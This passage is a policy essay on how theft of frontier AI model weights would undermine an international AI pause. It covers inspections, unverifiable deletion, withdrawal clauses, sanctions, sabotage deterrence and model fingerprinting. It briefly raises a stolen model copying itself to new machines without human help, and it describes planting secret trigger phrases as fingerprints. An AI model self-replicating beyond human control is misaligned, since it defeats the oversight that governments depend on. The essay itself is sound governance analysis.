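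Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors can no longer look only for large clusters, because a small one may be enough to run it. Suppose they used to look for sites with 10,000 chips. If eight chips are enough to run the stolen model, those 10,000 chips could be split among 1,250 sites, each able to run it. Inspectors would have to watch university departments, hospitals and small companies as well as the big data centres.

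Inspectors would also have to do a harder kind of checking. Under an ordinary cap, they only need to know that a cluster isn't training a large model. With a dangerous model circulating, Barnett says they would need either to detect forbidden uses, such as AI research or work on biological weapons, or to verify that the chips were running only approved models. The first option requires examining what people do with AI, and the second requires someone to approve every model, including the thousands of variants people make from open-weight ones.

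Governments could tighten the limit on unmonitored clusters. MIRI's draft lets the treaty's technical body change the permitted size immediately in an emergency, for 30 days unless the governing council objects. A limit on memory might work better than one on arithmetic, since a large model mainly needs memory. Barnett mentions such a limit as a defence against training runs spread over many small clusters, and it could also make a big stolen model harder to run. But it would do little about a smaller model that the thief had distilled from the stolen one, and it would not remove the chips that people already owned.

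### Why nobody can prove that the copies are gone

A thief who was caught could be told to delete the model, but even an honest thief could not prove that it had done so. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem even for the model's owner, which ought to be the easier case. Developers train a model on many chips at once and save many versions along the way, so many copies exist before training ends. Tamper-proof logs of training would help, but somebody might still extract the weights by measuring signals that leak from the hardware, and the developer could do this more easily than an outsider. Inspectors who arrived later could not rule out that a copy had already been moved elsewhere.

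With a thief, inspectors don't even have a log to start from. They could watch the thief erase a disk but would have no way to know about another disk in another city.

Inspectors can't confirm that every copy of the stolen weights has been deleted, which makes it harder to negotiate an end to sanctions. Sanctions usually come with a condition for lifting them, such as dismantling a factory while inspectors watch. If the condition is deleting the weights, the side that imposed the sanctions must either keep them forever or lift them on trust. A more useful condition would be one inspectors can check, such as closing undeclared computing sites.

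Barnett sorts 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI by how hard each would be to undo. He rates five "almost impossible" to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates losing track of existing chips as merely "difficult", because a determined government could still find many of them. Chips take up space and use electricity, which makes them easier to find than copies of a file. A released file can be in a thousand places within a day, and the problem remains if a government misses even one copy.

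A stolen model would be hardest to contain if it could acquire computing power and copy itself to new machines without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere. He doubts that even these would be sure to work.

### If the stolen model isn't dangerous enough

Not every theft of a frontier model would have these effects. Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing models because he judges that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If he is right, a theft gives one more user a model that many people already use. The thief may do a lot of harm with it, for example by breaking into networks. But the pause can survive such a theft, and perhaps several, because the cap still stops everyone from training a more dangerous model.

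Years of safe public use would not settle whether a model is dangerous under Barnett's definition, which covers models that become dangerous after modification. A model may be safe to use only because of safeguards that a thief could leave behind or remove. The relevant test is what a skilled and hostile user could do with the bare weights, and companies don't sell anything like that.

The other difficulty is that nobody knows exactly how capable a stolen model would have to be to end the pause. Barnett says there are no clear points of no return, and that governments might recognise a threshold only after passing it. Stealing the best open-weight model would change nothing, and stealing an ordinary commercial model would probably not end a mutual pause. It is much less clear that a pause would survive the theft of one of the strongest unreleased models, given how good the latest ones are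 at hacking and AI research.

### Should the owner keep pausing?

After a theft, the owner's government has to compare two harms. Roughly, it should keep pausing if the harm it expects from the thief's use of the model is smaller than the harm it expects from a renewed race. But training new models would not take away the thief's copy, so the government should count only the harm that a race would actually prevent:

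*keep pausing if (harm from the thief's use × share that resuming would prevent) < harm from a renewed race*

Invented numbers show how this works. Let 100 stand for the catastrophe that the pause is supposed to prevent.

A weak stolen model might help with hacking and fraud but not be much use for AI research. If it had a 10% chance of causing damage of 5, on a scale where a catastrophe is 100, its expected harm would be 0.5. If a renewed race would raise the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, the race's expected harm would be 5. With these numbers, the owner should keep pausing even if a race would prevent all the harm the thief might do.

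A strong model might automate most AI research. Suppose the thief has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe with it, an expected harm of 30. The owner has the same model, so a race would also be faster and more dangerous than before, with an expected harm of perhaps 15.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from the thief's use | 0.5 | 30 |
| Expected harm from a renewed race | 5 | 15 |
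| If resuming would prevent all of the thief's harm | Keep pausing | Resume |
| If resuming would prevent a third of it | Keep pausing | Keep pausing |

With the strong model, resuming makes sense only if it would prevent more than half of the thief's harm. It might if newer models could fix software flaws or stop biological attacks before the thief was ready. It would achieve much less if the thief's model could already cause a catastrophe by itself. The owner could also use its existing model for defence, which reduces the added benefit of resuming.

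Real governments will not do this calculation impartially. A president who thinks Chinese superiority would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe will add that to the harm from the thief's use of the model and resume development much sooner. Officials will also disagree about whether the stolen model is weak or strong, and those who always disliked the pause will tend to call it strong.

A third choice is to keep the cap and add controls on running models. If the stolen model is strong, this may be the only choice that deals with the actual problem, but it also needs the most intrusive inspections, and the members would have to agree on them just after one had stolen from another.

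### Withdrawal and four months' notice

A member that decides to resume development can cheat or leave the agreement. Many arms treaties let a state leave, with notice, if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. Finke recommends a similar clause for an AI agreement, with four months' notice. That is shorter than most treaties require, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites, although New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, required only three months.

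Finke chose four months based on how quickly a data centre could be built. He imagined a state outside the agreement buying enough chips to train at the legal limit and starting construction. The fastest such project took about four months, so members who gave notice when construction began could be free to train again by the time it finished. He did not have theft in mind, and a thief could be using a stolen model the same day, without building anything.

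The delay might not matter much if the thief is also a member of the agreement, because the thief can't legally train anything better than the stolen model while the notice runs. The delay matters more if the thief is outside the agreement and has plenty of chips, because it could spend those four months training better models while the owner waited.

A short notice period also helps a thief who wants to leave. China could steal the best American model, give notice the next day, and start training four months later from the same level as the United States. MIRI's draft would make this harder, because a state that withdraws must help to neutralise its large clusters over twelve months, and the other members may still act against it afterwards if it races. But a great power probably would not hand over its chips when it left.

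If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state might try to leave under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Finke explains that this article allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties had not foreseen the change and it radically transforms their obligations. Negotiators of an AI pause would almost certainly have discussed weight theft, so the victim could hardly call it unforeseen. They would do better to specify in the treaty how a victim may respond to a theft, including steps short of withdrawal.

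Past withdrawals from arms control treaties have caused long disputes. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, reversed the decision before the notice period ended, and left in 2003. According to Finke, the United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's departure as legitimate. Russia suspended its participation in New START, alleging that the United States had not complied with the treaty.

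### False accusations

A state that wants to leave a pause could falsely claim that someone had stolen its model weights. It could base the claim on real attempts, since spies will certainly have tried.

Honest mistakes about theft are probably a bigger risk. Suppose a Chinese model suddenly improves during a mutual pause. China may have stolen a model, or it may have found a better training method within the legal limit. Say there is a 10% chance that it stole a model, that a theft would produce a suspicious improvement 80% of the time, and that honest research would do so 20% of the time. The chance that theft explains a suspicious improvement is then 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. An accusation based on the improvement alone would be wrong more than two times out of three.

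Jason Ross Arnold describes a similar danger in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, taking it for a rush towards superintelligence, and responding with sabotage. He adds that spying to check on a rival's progress is hard to tell apart from spying to steal its secrets. An American company that catches a Chinese agent in its network may not know which the agent was doing. During a pause, each side would want to do some spying to check that the other was obeying it.

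The members could set up a joint technical panel to examine such claims before anyone responded. MIRI's draft already provides for inspections at 24 hours' notice when a credible concern arises. An inspection could find an undeclared machine running the owner's model, but finding nothing would prove little.

### Could a theft strengthen the pause?

A theft could also persuade people that the restrictions are too weak. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 increased support for slowing down, and a serious attack with stolen weights might do the same. It would show that existing models are dangerous, which is an argument against building stronger ones. It would also make it harder for governments to keep putting off paying for better security.

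But people could draw the opposite lesson, that rivals cheat and waiting for them is foolish. In *AI 2027*, the theft leads to tighter security and a faster race. Foreign governments demand a pause only later, after news that OpenBrain's own model may be out of control. Real reactions would probably depend on what people feared most at the time. If the thief was a small state or a criminal group, the great powers could blame it and keep cooperating with each other. A theft by one of the great powers would be more likely to end the pause.

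### Sanctions and prosecution

Members could threaten a thief with sanctions. MIRI cites North Korea, which built nuclear weapons and has suffered crippling sanctions, as an example of what holdouts could expect, but North Korea still has the weapons. Sanctions are most likely to deter a small state that depends on trade with the members. They would deter China or the United States less, since each can hurt the other in return.

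Prosecution mainly deters insiders. Jones (2026) describes Linwei Ding's conviction for stealing Google's secrets as the first AI-related economic espionage case, and it shows other employees that they might go to prison. A hacker who works for a foreign government and never leaves their home country has much less to fear. Just Security argues that companies' technical defences against distillation will not deter Chinese labs unless the government also acts. Something similar is probably true of theft, where the company has even fewer ways to punish the culprit.

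### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a harsher kind of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that could give its owner lasting dominance. The sabotage would start with covert interference and could escalate to cyberattacks or, at worst, missiles. If each side believes the threat, neither starts such a project.

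Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that states could not reliably tell when a rival had gone too far, and that sabotage would probably only delay a project. It notes that Stuxnet is thought to have affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that delay and extra cost are useful even if they don't stop a determined rival. They also say the threat does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because states would sabotage a dangerous project to stop it rather than to take revenge.

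That reply is reasonable for projects that need enormous data centres, but it doesn't help much with stolen weights. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves point out that these sites are easy to attack because they are too large and hot to hide underground, whereas a machine with a few chips is small and cool enough to hide. Once a thief has the file, the victim can't undo the theft by bombing something. It can only punish the thief, which MIRI considers more likely to escalate. Sabotage could still deter the thief from using the stolen model to start a large project of its own.

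MAIM also conflicts with good security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that a regime based on sabotage needs projects secure enough to keep out criminals but open enough for rival states to see and damage. SL5 is supposed to keep those states out. A company that reached it would protect its weights but also remove the access that the threat of sabotage depends on, and a rival might take this as preparation for a secret race. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They offer no evidence about how likely this is, but the possibility is a reason to pair better security with inspections or some other reassurance.

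*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds a risk of escalation both under deterrence and in an open race. A verified pause should need fewer threats than either, as long as its members trust the inspections.

### Fingerprints

An owner can fingerprint a model by training it to answer secret phrases in an unusual way. This could help to identify the model after a theft and settle some accusations, but it can't prevent the theft.

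To convince other countries, the owner would need to show that it had not made up the test after the fact. It could give a neutral body an encrypted record of the phrase and the answer before any theft, then reveal the key when it made its accusation. Once the owner reveals a phrase, the thief can train the model to stop giving that answer, so the owner would want to plant several. It could also give each site's copy a different fingerprint to show which site a stolen copy came from.

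Ordinary users must also never see the answer. Otherwise a rival's model might learn it through distillation, and the owner would accuse the rival of stealing weights when it had only copied outputs.

The main weakness of fingerprints is that someone has to be able to query the suspected copy. That is easy if the thief publishes the model or sells access to it, but a spy agency would keep its copy in a locked building and show only the results of its work. Inspectors could try the secret phrases on models in declared data centres, so fingerprints might at least stop a member from running a stolen model in the places where that is easiest. A thief could also retrain the model to damage the fingerprints, although it wouldn't know whether it had found them all.

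### Letting rivals use the models

Members could also make theft less worthwhile by offering supervised access to the best existing models. MIRI proposes letting countries that join use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and giving poorer ones technical help. A small state that wants AI for its hospitals and schools would then gain very little from a stolen copy and would risk losing its access if caught.

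Supervised access wouldn't satisfy a state that wanted a model for hacking or weapons research, because the supervisors would refuse those requests. Lohn thinks China has recently gained a reason to steal models because it could use them for hacking, so supervised access might be least effective at deterring China, the most important potential thief. The supervisors would also see what each country asked, and no army would put its war plans into a rival's computer. Running the models at a neutral site might reduce this problem a little, but it would create one more place to steal them from.

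Access also makes distillation easier. That matters little among members who have all stopped large training runs, but offering the same access to a holdout with its own big cluster would be a mistake.

### Does a pause hand the lead to thieves?

Many opponents of a pause think it would threaten the American lead in AI. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race by making the open-weight model everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan would threaten both. His argument doesn't depend on theft, but theft strengthens it, because a rival could take the leader's best model and continue developing it. Scher and colleagues, who want a pause, list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks.

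MIRI answers that a coalition can contain holdouts if it controls the chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three American and Korean companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. If these countries joined with China, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to build modern AI hardware, and its existing chips would gradually wear out.

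This answer is good for training but weaker for stolen weights, because a thief needs few chips to run a model. MIRI says countries without large numbers of chips could not run existing high-end models at a competitive cost. That would matter to a company selling AI services, but a spy agency would pay far more than the market price to break into one important network. The coalition could therefore prevent a holdout from building a better model and still do very little about the one it had stolen.

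If the United States paused and China did not, the opponents would be largely right, because China makes its own chips and a coalition without it could not contain it in this way. The opponents' case is much weaker against a mutual pause with good inspections. The thief could then catch up but would have trouble getting ahead, unless the stolen model could do most of the research needed to get round the cap. In that case, the holdout's chips would still wear out over several years, but better methods could make the remaining ones sufficient before then.
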